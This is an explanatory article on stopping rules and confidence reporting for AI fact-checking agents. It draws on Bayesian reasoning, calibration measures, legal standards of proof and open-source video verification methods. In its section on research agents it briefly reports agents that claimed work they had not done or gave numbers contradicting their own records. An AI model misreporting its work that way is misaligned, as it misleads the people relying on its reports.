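# When an AI agent checking a claim should stop, and how it should report its confidence

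## What open-ended verification asks of an agent

Open-ended verification means checking a claim when no procedure can settle it with certainty and the checker could always look for more evidence. Journalists do this when they check a politician's statement, as do open-source analysts, who work from public material such as social media posts, satellite images and company records. In recent years developers have given some of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can call tools such as a web search, read the results and choose their next step. Such an agent has to decide when it has looked long enough and report how sure it is of its answer.

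There is little research on how well agents handle open-ended verification in real investigations. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and finds much work on collecting and analysing material, little on verifying it, and no shared benchmark for comparing systems. Much of what follows therefore relies on evidence from fact-checking benchmarks and from related tasks such as question answering and coding.

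An invented case shows what the work involves. Someone posts a video and says that it shows a strike on a named depot, on 3 May, by force X. An agent must check this. Its conclusion would rest on a chain of four inferences, or links:

- The footage is genuine, so nobody generated or doctored it.
- The camera was at the depot.
- The recording dates from 3 May.
- The weapon is one that only force X uses.

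Evidence for one link may not support the next. Matching the buildings to a satellite image can show where the video was recorded but not when. The links also fail in different ways. If the video was recorded on another day, the claim is false. If force Y uses the same weapon, force X may still have carried out the strike, but the video is no longer evidence that it did.

### The agent loop

An agent works through a claim in rounds. For the date of the depot video, one round might go like this:

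1. **Query.** The model writes a search, for instance for older copies of the clip, using a still frame from it.
2. **Read.** The search tool returns a list of results. The model opens one and notes who posted the clip and when.
3. **Update.** The model revises what it takes as known and what is still open.
4. **Decide.** The model either picks the next question or stops and gives a verdict.

*ReAct* (2022) introduced an early form of this alternation between reasoning and acting, and tested it on FEVER, a set of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia pages. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) models the process as a sequential decision problem. At each turn, the agent sees the claim and the full history of its own steps and their results, then chooses to search, visit a page, or stop with one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information. It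 can make at most 30 tool calls. Each query determines which evidence the agent will have when it makes its next choice, so a poor early search can limit what it finds later.

The update step is easy to overlook. Many agents add each result to a growing prompt, and the oldest material drops out when the prompt gets too long. *The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, 2026) gives the example of an agent running GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, that had to name the mother of the screenwriter of *WarGames*. The agent found a passage with her name in round two. By rounds eight to ten, its reasoning no longer mentioned the screenwriters' mothers, and its answer was wrong. The paper's remedy is a short record of confirmed facts and open questions, which the harness rewrites after every round. A harness is the software around a language model that runs its tools, keeps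 its records and can force it to stop.

Systems end the loop in different ways. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) gets at most eight rounds and returns a verdict with a confidence. In *MERMAID* (2026), the harness forces a verdict once the agent reaches a step limit. The system in *RW-Post* (2025), which checks posts that combine images and text, starts another round when the model's confidence is low or the claim remains unverified. Because this system uses confidence to decide whether to continue, an overconfident model will also stop too soon.

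### Tasks with a decisive check and tasks without one

Unlike the depot video, a mathematical proof in a formal language can be checked by a program such as Lean, which tests every step against fixed rules and accepts or rejects the whole proof. An agent can fail a thousand times and lose only time and money, because it needs just one accepted proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but the agent does not need to judge whether it has enough evidence.

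Nothing plays that role when an agent dates a video. Shadows narrow down the time of day and the season, but the sun follows nearly the same path on two dates a year. The weather in the clip may match the records for 3 May and for forty other days. The earliest upload the agent can find shows only the latest date the video could have been filmed, and an earlier copy may be on a channel that no search engine covers. It can also be easier to disprove a date than to confirm it. A reliably dated copy from 1 May would rule out 3 May, while confirming 3 May usually takes several clues that each leave some doubt.

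Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the automation of AI research in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In their view, there is "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite a study that all three co-wrote. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

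In those runs, both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of their model credits spent. They stopped even though none of their self-reviews, across dozens of rounds of revision, had recommended acceptance, which was a clear sign that the work fell short.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account from the same team, calls the findings tentative and acknowledges that its authors are known for a particular position in this debate. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) provides a larger sample from a different source. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on open problems that scientists at US national laboratories supplied. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the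 agent reported work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

So the gap looks real. It is harder to say whether it is growing, since each of these studies covers a single point in time. Research is also a bigger job than checking a claim, but in both the agent has to judge for itself when the work is good enough.

### Two ways to stop at the wrong time

Premature stopping means concluding when the agent could still, with acceptable effort, find evidence that would probably change the answer. Over-searching means continuing when further results cannot be expected to improve the answer.

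Kausik and colleagues print a trace of each. In one, an agent had to find out who had performed at a concert on the birthday of Melanie's daughter. The answer was in a long record of conversations, but the agent ran one search, read five passages and declared the question unanswerable. In the other, an agent used all ten of its rounds switching between two wordings of the same query, then answered wrongly. Repeating those queries could not help the second agent, though a different one might have.

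Accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, is the usual way to score an agent, but it can hide both stopping too early and stopping too late. For example, three agents could each check 100 claims and get 70 right. The first answers after a single search and gets many of its right answers by luck or from what the model learned in training. The second typically finds the deciding page on its fifth search but keeps searching until its thirtieth. The third stops when it should.

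Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, get around this by grading the evidence at every turn. They ask whether it is clear and whether it is sufficient, and an ideal agent answers if and only if it is both. Answering on poor evidence then counts as an error even when the answer happens to be right, and so does holding back on good evidence. (They call this match between evidence and answering "calibration", which is not the sense the word has below.)

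Measuring cost alongside accuracy reveals over-searching. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, let o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, run zero to 19 searches per question. Accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at around seven searches, while the cost per correct response kept rising. The test set also included questions that nobody can answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. The more the model searched, the less often it declined to answer these. Accuracy on answerable questions alone would not show either problem.

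An agent can reach a wrong verdict without having stopped at the wrong time. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced the evidence for 293 claims through a system built on one small open model. They began with small collections in which the right passages were easy to find. A version that searched only once labelled 34 claims "not enough information" although the reference answer was a definite yes or no. In 33 of those cases, the model already had the complete evidence. Sometimes the model didn't give a definite verdict, and sometimes it did but an automatic rule overturned it. Versions that kept searching made two to nine times as many model calls with no consistent gain.

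With the full source collections, where evidence was much harder to find, the accuracy of the single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and further searching did not recover the loss. One small model is too little to generalise from, but when an agent answers "not enough information", the problem may not be that it stopped searching too soon.

### Updating on evidence

To decide whether to go on, an agent needs some way to say how far each find has moved it. Odds make the arithmetic short. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then reads:

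new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an agent is checking a rumour that a factory has closed, and initially gives it a 20% probability of being true. It finds that the factory's phone line is dead. If 60% of closed factories have a dead line and 10% of working ones do, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. Next the agent finds a job advertisement that the factory posted last week. If a closed factory had a 5% chance of posting one and a working factory had a 25% chance, the ratio is 0.2. The odds fall to 0.3 and the probability to about 23%, close to the initial 20%. If the agent had stopped after the phone call, it would have reported the rumour as more likely true than not.

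Using the ratio also helps an agent avoid the common mistake of asking only whether evidence fits the claim. Smoke in the depot video fits a strike on 3 March as well as it fits one on 3 May, so its likelihood ratio for the date link is 1 and it should not change the agent's confidence in that link. The agent can multiply ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something that the earlier pieces did not contain. For example, ten posts that copy one original are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

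### Scoring stated confidence

Stated confidence is the probability an agent reports, in words or numbers, that its answer is right. An agent that thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true and answers "false" should state 80%. A single case can't show whether 80% was the right figure. To judge that, we need a batch of answers known to be right or wrong, and we need to check the stated confidence for two different qualities.

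Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases that prove correct: of the answers given at 80%, about 80% should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Three measures are in common use:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** puts answers of similar confidence into groups, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Zero is perfect.
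- **AUROC** measures discrimination. It is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, carries higher confidence than a wrong answer picked at random, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.
- **The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and both qualities affect it.

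Suppose two agents each give ten answers, six right and four wrong. Agent A states 60% confidence every time. Agent B states 99% on the six right answers and 90% on the four wrong ones.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Agent B | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.32 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate at all. Its stated confidence tells a reader how often it tends to be right, but not which answers to trust. Agent B is badly overconfident, stating 90% on answers that are always wrong, but its ranking is flawless. A reader who knew its record could accept every answer at 99%, reject the rest and make no mistakes. Agent A still gets the better Brier score, which is a reason not to rely on any one of these numbers. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Putting all of Agent B's answers into a single group from 90% to 100% lowers its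 ECE from 0.37 to 0.35, although the agent has not changed.

Real agents can end up close to Agent A. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to estimate how likely finished code was to work, and the estimates were far too high. For one model, GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling the estimates to fit the outcomes cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But its AUROC before rescaling was only 0.58, with a margin of error that included chance. Because this kind of rescaling does not change the order of the estimates, they still barely helped distinguish working code from broken code, even though they were now accurate on average.

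## Setting the question, the rival explanations and the standard of proof

Before its first search, an agent should write down the exact claim, the links it depends on, the other explanations that could account for the evidence, and its standard of proof. The standard of proof is the probability a claim must reach before the agent reports it as established.

Human investigators already plan in a similar way. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide from the UN human rights office and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, has investigators prepare a plan before any online inquiry. *The Responsible Open Source Investigations Workbook*, from the non-profit The Engine Room, has them write down their goal and how they will know they have reached it.

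An agent that makes these choices later can fit them to what it has found. Suppose it learns that someone recorded the depot video on 1 May. If it never wrote down the date as part of the claim, it can report that the video shows a strike "in early May" and treat the discovery as confirmation. Similarly, if it reaches a probability of 88% before picking a standard, it can pick 85% so that the claim passes.

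People do something similar. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. One chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, describes how most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it, and look no further if it does. But the same evidence often supports other answers too.

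The plan can still change. An agent will often find a new explanation halfway through and should add it to the list. Loosening the claim or lowering the standard of proof is more suspect. A harness can store the original plan where the agent cannot overwrite it and log each change with a reason.

### Links that evidence could refute

A link is only useful if some possible finding would count against it. "The attack fits force X's usual tactics" is a poor link, because almost any attack could fit. The four links in the depot example are better:

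| Link | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The footage is genuine | The original clip, without the explosion |
| The camera was at the depot | A building in the video that the depot does not have |
| The recording dates from 3 May | A reliably dated copy from 1 May |
| Only force X uses the weapon | Proof that force Y has fired the same weapon |

Whether refuting a link also refutes the claim depends on the claim's wording. A copy of the video from 1 May would refute "this video shows a strike on 3 May", but "force X struck the depot on 3 May" could still be true.

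That is one reason to allow three verdicts: established, refuted and unresolved. An agent limited to "true" and "false" would have to deny the strike if it failed to prove it. Heuer makes the same distinction between an unproven hypothesis, which no evidence supports, and a disproved one, which positive evidence contradicts. He warns that if analysts drop an unproven hypothesis early, they stop looking for evidence that might support it.

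### Deriving the standard of proof

How sure an agent should be before it reports a claim as established depends on what the two possible errors cost. Call the cost of reporting a false claim as established C_false, and the cost of withholding a true finding C_missed. If the claim has probability p, reporting it carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and withholding it carries an expected cost of p × C_missed. The agent should report the claim when reporting costs no more than withholding:

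(1 − p) × C_false ≤ p × C_missed

Solving for p gives the standard of proof:

p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

In the depot example, falsely accusing force X is 19 times as harmful as withholding a true finding. The standard of proof is therefore a probability of 19 / (19 + 1), or 0.95. At a probability of 0.90, the expected harm is 0.10 × 19 = 1.9 from reporting and 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 from withholding, so the agent should withhold the finding.

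Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to estimate either cost separately. The ratio also determines how much evidence the agent needs, because the odds of the claim must reach C_false / C_missed. For the depot, the odds must reach 19. An agent that started at 20%, or odds of 0.25, would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 76. The sequential probability ratio test, a classic stopping rule from statistics, uses thresholds of this kind.

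The same reasoning sets a standard for "refuted". If wrongly denying a true claim is also 19 times as bad as withholding a correct denial, the agent should report a claim as refuted if its probability of being true is 0.05 or below. A claim with a probability between 0.05 and 0.95 is unresolved.

The person who commissions the check should decide how bad each kind of error is relative to the other, since the agent cannot know what the finding is for. An editor who is only deciding whether to send a reporter to the depot might regard a wasted trip and a missed story as equally bad. The standard of proof would then be 0.5, even though the video and the evidence are the same.

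### Standards of proof in law

Courts vary their standards in a similar way. In most civil cases in England and the United States, a claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. This means a probability just above 0.5, which makes sense if errors in either direction are about equally harmful. US courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some more serious decisions, such as committing a person to a psychiatric hospital against their will. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

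Courts generally avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the standard of proof is a probability of guilt of about 0.91, slightly below the standard for the depot.

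The standard can also rise as a case advances. Judges at the International Criminal Court need reasonable grounds to believe that a suspect committed a crime before they issue an arrest warrant, substantial grounds before they confirm charges, and proof beyond reasonable doubt before they convict. An agent could likewise use one standard for passing a lead to a human investigator and a much higher one for publishing an accusation.

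Rules on admissibility determine which evidence a court will consider, while the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be as a whole. In IWPR's *Integrating OSINT into Justice Processes* (2023), George Katz of the investigative group Bellingcat says his unit built its method around English rules of evidence, which he considers the strictest. A video that meets those rules can be considered by a court but may still prove very little.

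### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's remedy for settling on the first plausible answer is a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. It has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include your own assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but don't.
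3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reword, merge or add hypotheses where needed.
5. Take one hypothesis at a time and try to disprove it. The most likely hypothesis is usually the one with the least evidence against it.
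6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, and what would follow if those were wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that did not come first.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

For the depot video, part of the matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Strike by X on 3 May | Strike by Y on 3 May | Accident on 3 May | Older footage |
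|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke over the depot | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Satellite images show the damage only after 3 May | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Missile fragments on the ground | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

An agent that looked only at the first column would see three pieces of evidence for a strike by force X. The full matrix shows that the smoke doesn't help choose between the explanations, and that no evidence so far distinguishes force X from force Y. The agent should therefore search next for evidence about the weapon.

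### Does the procedure work?

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) report different results from the same experiment, which tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. The two papers therefore do not independently confirm each other.

The researchers randomly assigned half of the analysts to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it. The other half could work however they liked and took the course afterwards. Both groups had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of the traits the man had. If the traits are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a correct answer from these numbers: 46% for the Conda tribe,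 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the traits | 0.68 | 0.17 |

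The differences in the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance. Random numbers would have given an average error of 0.33, so neither group did well. The last two differences are statistically significant. ACH made analysts better at recognising which evidence was useful, but it didn't make their conclusions more accurate.

One likely reason is that ACH has no step for considering how probable each hypothesis was to begin with. In this task, without the population shares, the same calculation puts Acanda first, at 36%, although only one person in 20 belongs to that tribe.

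The scoring rule that analysts now learn with ACH is another weakness. They rate each piece of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative scores. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, a hypothesis with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 loses to a hypothesis with three ratings of 0, one of 1 and one of −1, because the rule ignores all the support for the first hypothesis. A single finding can rarely rule out a hypothesis in intelligence work; if it could, ignoring support might make sense. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, complains more broadly that Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson blame failures on psychological bias and overlook errors of logic.

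Few of the trained analysts followed the procedure closely. Dhami and colleagues found that only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as the course had taught them, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. The experiment therefore tests ACH as analysts use it after half a day of training, and is weaker evidence about ACH carried out exactly as taught.

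Defenders of ACH can also reply that the task was unrealistic, since real cases don't come with exact percentages and a complete list of hypotheses. Both papers already address this objection, arguing that there is no reason to expect a method that fails on an easy problem to help on a harder one. That is a fair answer about weighing evidence. But the task gave the analysts all four hypotheses, so it could not test what could be ACH's main benefit, which is helping people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed.

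But nobody should assume, without testing, that structured analytic techniques help. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that US agencies were using these techniques more but not systematically evaluating them. They suggested controlled experiments under realistic conditions.

An agent can keep the list of hypotheses and the matrix but replace the scoring. Heuer himself suggested refining the matrix by writing in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The agent can then start from a prior probability for each hypothesis and apply Bayes' rule. The harness should make sure that the final probabilities add up to 1. Mandel and colleagues calculated that dividing each analyst's four probabilities by their sum would have cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.13 across both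 groups.

### When the true explanation is not on the list

Forcing the probabilities to add up to 1 can bring a false explanation close to certainty. This can happen when the true explanation is missing, because the false ones then share all of the probability.

Take the rumour that a factory has closed, which again starts at 20%. This time the agent finds a dead phone line, an empty car park and no sign over the gate. Suppose the chance of finding all three is 30% at a closed factory and 0.05% at a working one. The likelihood ratio is then 600, which raises the probability that the factory has closed to more than 99%.

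But the company may have moved the factory across town. Suppose the agent gives this a prior probability of 5%, taken from the 80% it gave to "working", and a move would produce the same three findings at the old site 60% of the time. The probability of closure is then only about 66%. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 600 to about 8 because "not closed" now includes an explanation that makes the findings likely.

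*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* acknowledges that people are poor at thinking of every possibility. Heuer's example is India's 1998 nuclear tests. US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. He argues that analysts using the method would have listed the hypothesis that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations. That possibility is easier to see in hindsight, but it was hardly far-fetched.

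No list of explanations is sure to be complete, so an agent should add a residual hypothesis, "something else", and give it some probability from the start. Nobody can say how likely the evidence would be under an explanation nobody has thought of, so a cautious choice is to assume that the evidence is as likely under "something else" as under the leading hypothesis. If the agent had never thought of a move but had reserved 5% for "something else", it would have given closure a probability of about 80%. More evidence of the same kind could not have raised that figure, because each new find would have been equally likely under both hypotheses. With a standard of 0.95, the agent would have reported the rumour as unresolved.

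This assumption will sometimes hold back a true finding. To overcome it, the agent needs evidence that would be surprising under almost any other explanation, such as an official notice that the company has shut the factory and dismissed its staff. The agent can also try to replace "something else" with specific explanations and test those.

If the evidence fits every listed hypothesis poorly, the list may be incomplete. Suppose the evidence had a one in 1,000 chance under one hypothesis and a one in 100,000 chance under the other. The likelihood ratio would be 100, which would seem to support the first hypothesis strongly, and the agent would notice the poor fit only if it looked at the two probabilities themselves. Small probabilities are a good reason to look for another explanation before reporting the leading one, but they don't prove that the list is incomplete, because any sufficiently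 detailed set of findings is improbable.

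## Weighing sources and counting each one once

Once an agent has written down its claim, the rival explanations and its standard of proof, it can start collecting evidence. It has to judge how strongly each item supports the claim and whether the item adds anything new. Both judgements depend on where the item came from.

### How investigators verify a video

The *Berkeley Protocol*, by OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, divides verification into checks of the source, the file and the content. Investigators then compare the three for consistency.

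Examining the source means finding out who posted the video and what else that account has posted. If the account's owner claims to have filmed the depot, other posts from the same days should place them in the area. Investigators also ask who employs or funds the owner, and whether they have ties to either side. Many accounts are anonymous, but this doesn't rule a video out, because there are other ways to authenticate it.

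The file may contain metadata, such as the time and place of recording. Social media platforms often remove this metadata or convert the upload into a new file with new metadata. In a converted copy, "created 3 May" may only be the date the platform processed the upload.

Examining the content includes geolocation, or working out where the camera was. An investigator picks out distinctive features and looks for the same arrangement on maps and satellite images. A matching water tower is weak evidence on its own, but few places also have a bend in the road and a row of four storage tanks in the same order.

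Working out when someone recorded the video is called chronolocation. If a 12-metre lamp post casts a 12-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. At a given place and date, the sun is at that height at most twice, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the shadow's direction shows which. The investigator has to assume a date to work out the time of day this way.

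Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), whose lawyers helped design the method, describe the daily routine in more detail in *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine* (2022). Investigators look for the earliest online copy of each video and credit whoever posted it, even if they first saw it elsewhere. They log their search terms, including small variations, while software saves every page they visit. They must also pursue alternative explanations.

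OHCHR and the Human Rights Center prefer to call the earliest copy the "first copy found online", since the original may have circulated in private messages or disappeared.

An agent can misread even the date of a post. Bellingcat and GLAN warn that Telegram, a messaging app, displays times in the time zone of the reader's device. If an agent's server is set three hours behind the depot's local time, a post from 1 a.m. on 4 May will appear as 10 p.m. on 3 May.

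Their method separates examinable content, such as videos, satellite images and flight logs, from descriptive content, such as news articles and published witness statements. Descriptive content can be very reliable, but an investigator can't compare it with a map. The distinction also explains why a biased account can still be useful. If the buildings in its video match the depot, the match holds no matter who posted the video, although the caption still needs separate support.

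First-hand material can be hard to find with a search engine. One investigator with a new research account initially saw mainstream coverage such as the BBC's, and the algorithms took about a week to start showing him local Ukrainian and Russian posts. An agent that starts every task with a fresh session may see only mainstream coverage, much of which repeats the same few original sources.

There is little evidence on how accurate this method is. George Katz, the Bellingcat investigator, told IWPR about two mock trials built around a video of an alleged airstrike in Yemen. The first examined whether an English court would admit the video, and the second considered it on its merits. Neither measured how often investigators get a place or date wrong. According to GLAN's *Justice and Accountability Unit*, the joint unit that used the method closed in July 2025, though GLAN still works with open-source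 evidence.

Katz also said his unit had seen little fabricated material but regularly came across images recycled from earlier events. For the depot video, that would be a reason to give "older footage" a higher prior probability than "fake". But he said this in 2023, and AI-generated video has become much more convincing since.

### Common errors

*Seven Deadly Sins of Bad Open Source Research*, written by three Bellingcat researchers and republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), lists frequent mistakes: leaving out the original source, letting a cause affect the work, failing to archive material, lacking context, misusing tools, editing footage and racing to be first.

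Accounts that collect war footage often make a video harder to trace by reposting it without a link and adding their own watermark, which makes a reverse image search less reliable. Other accounts replace the sound with music, which can remove evidence. In Bellingcat's investigation into the shooting of the Colombian journalist Abelardo Liz, the original audio helped to show where the gunfire came from.

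People who lack context overestimate how strongly a finding supports a claim. In December 2023, people online took a private jet's flight from Anaheim to Toronto as evidence that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was about to join the Toronto Blue Jays. The passenger was a Canadian businessman, and nobody seems to have asked how often private jets fly that route.

People make the same mistake with satellite fire data, which also include planned burning. Suppose satellites detect heat at a refinery on 90 days out of 100 because it burns off gas. Heat there on the day of an alleged attack then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. At a warehouse where they detect heat on one day in 100, the ratio could be as high as 100.

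Amateurs have repeatedly named innocent people as attackers because of a shared name or a similar face, including after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. If 200 people in a city share the attacker's name, and one of them is the attacker, each has a 0.5% chance of being the attacker based on the name alone.

### Grading sources and information

Bellingcat and GLAN deliberately avoid formal confidence grades. Intelligence services often use them. The most common system is the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO now uses. An analyst gives the source a letter and the information a number:

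| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: no basis for judging | 6: no basis for judging |

Analysts should choose the letter for the source's reliability and the number for the claim's credibility separately, since a reliable source can pass on a false rumour and an unreliable one can be right. F and 6 mean that there is no basis for a judgement, not that the source or claim is bad. An account that nobody has dealt with before gets an F, and most eyewitness accounts would probably start there.

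Experiments suggest people don't use the code very consistently. Research from 1968 found that analysts mostly choose matching grades such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests they don't judge the letter and the number separately. In 1975, Samet asked US Army captains which of two camps an enemy was more likely to attack, given the codes on the reports about each camp. The captains also assigned a probability to each code. In about a third of cases, these probabilities didn't support their choice of camp.

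Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) asked analysts to judge the same codes twice. The analysts' answers seemed to change more when a code's letter and number conflicted, as in A5, than when they agreed, as in A1. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), a team that included Mandel, repeated the test with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. They used a different measure of error and did not find the same pattern. In both groups, average error was lowest for codes that conflicted moderately, such as A3. The team found a similar result when they rescored the 2023 data.

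The choice of measure matters because answers for A1 and E5 are often near 100 or 0. The 2023 measure tends to give such answers lower error scores, while the new one penalises them slightly. It is therefore still unclear whether conflicting grades make people less consistent. Kelly and colleagues also showed participants only the codes, not reports, so the experiment is weak evidence of how analysts weigh a report they can read.

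Another drawback of the code for an agent is that neither grade is a likelihood ratio. The number already reflects how well the information fits with everything else the agent knows, so converting it into a ratio and multiplying would count that other evidence twice.

A source's record is a better starting point. Suppose a channel could have reported on 50 rumoured strikes that proved real and 50 that proved false. It reported 40 of the real ones and 10 of the false ones as fact. The channel was therefore four times as likely to report a strike as fact when it was real (80%) as when it was false (20%). The agent can use a likelihood ratio of 4 for a new report from this channel, provided the new case resembles the old ones.

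### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose three accounts with that record post the depot clip, each with a caption saying that it shows the strike on 3 May. The agent starts with a probability of 0.20 for the claim, or odds of 0.25. If it treats the three posts as independent, the odds become:

0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

This is a probability of 0.94, just below the depot's standard of 0.95. But if two of the accounts reposted the first account's clip and caption, and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, each repost has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds are then 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 0.50.

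Often the agent can't tell whether an account copied. Let *c* be the probability that a later account copied the first one without checking. If it worked on its own, it would report a true claim with probability *h* and a false claim with probability *f*. The likelihood ratio of its post, once the agent has seen the first one, is:

(*c* + (1 − *c*) × *h*) / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*)

Copying adds the same amount to the top and the bottom, which pulls the ratio towards 1. With *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, as in the channel's record, three posts have the following effect:

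| Chance that each later account copied | Likelihood ratio of each later post | Probability after three posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Even a small chance of copying can make a later post almost worthless as evidence if few accounts would have reported the claim on their own. With *h* = 0.04 and *f* = 0.01, an independent post has a likelihood ratio of 4. A 10% chance of copying reduces that to about 1.25, because copying is then the most likely reason for a second post.

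The formula assumes that people copy blindly. If an account checks clips before reposting them, it will repost true ones more often, so its repost is some evidence that the clip is true. Accounts can also be dependent without copying each other. For example, two supporters of force Y might both blame force X for any explosion, whatever the evidence.

To estimate *c*, the agent can compare details across sources. Two independent witnesses may both name a street correctly, but they are unlikely to misspell it in the same way. A shared crop, watermark or wrong date also suggests copying.

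### Testing the "two independent sources" rule

Many journalists require two independent sources before they publish a claim. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how strong the sources are, how plausible the claim was to begin with, or how much harm an error would do.

In the depot example, two independent posts, each with a ratio of 4, raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.80, short of the 0.95 standard. Two sources would meet it only if each had a ratio of about 8.7. Each would need a ratio of about 4.4 if the claim had started at 0.50, or about 43 if it had started at 0.01.

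The rule can also be too strict, because a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise the probability of the depot claim from 0.20 to 0.96 without a second source.

Independence is the easiest part of the rule to get wrong. Two newspapers with different owners may rely on the same news agency. If there is a 50% chance that the second depot post is a copy, the claim's probability after two posts is 0.60 rather than 0.80. An agent should therefore look for a second source that could not have repeated the first one's mistake, such as a satellite image, which doesn't depend on a caption.

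### How well agents trace provenance

*LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether research agents mistake copies for independent sources. In one example, an agent dates the founding of a place called Veramoor to 1204 and describes this as "widely documented across multiple sources". Every page the agent read gives that year, but their citations all lead back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. The agent had retrieved the post, so it could have seen the problem.

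The benchmark hides the common origin in different ways. In one arrangement, every page cites the weak source directly, so an agent that follows citations back one step will find it. In another, two pages each cite a different intermediate page, and both intermediate pages cite the weak source. An agent that goes back only one step would conclude that the first two pages are independent.

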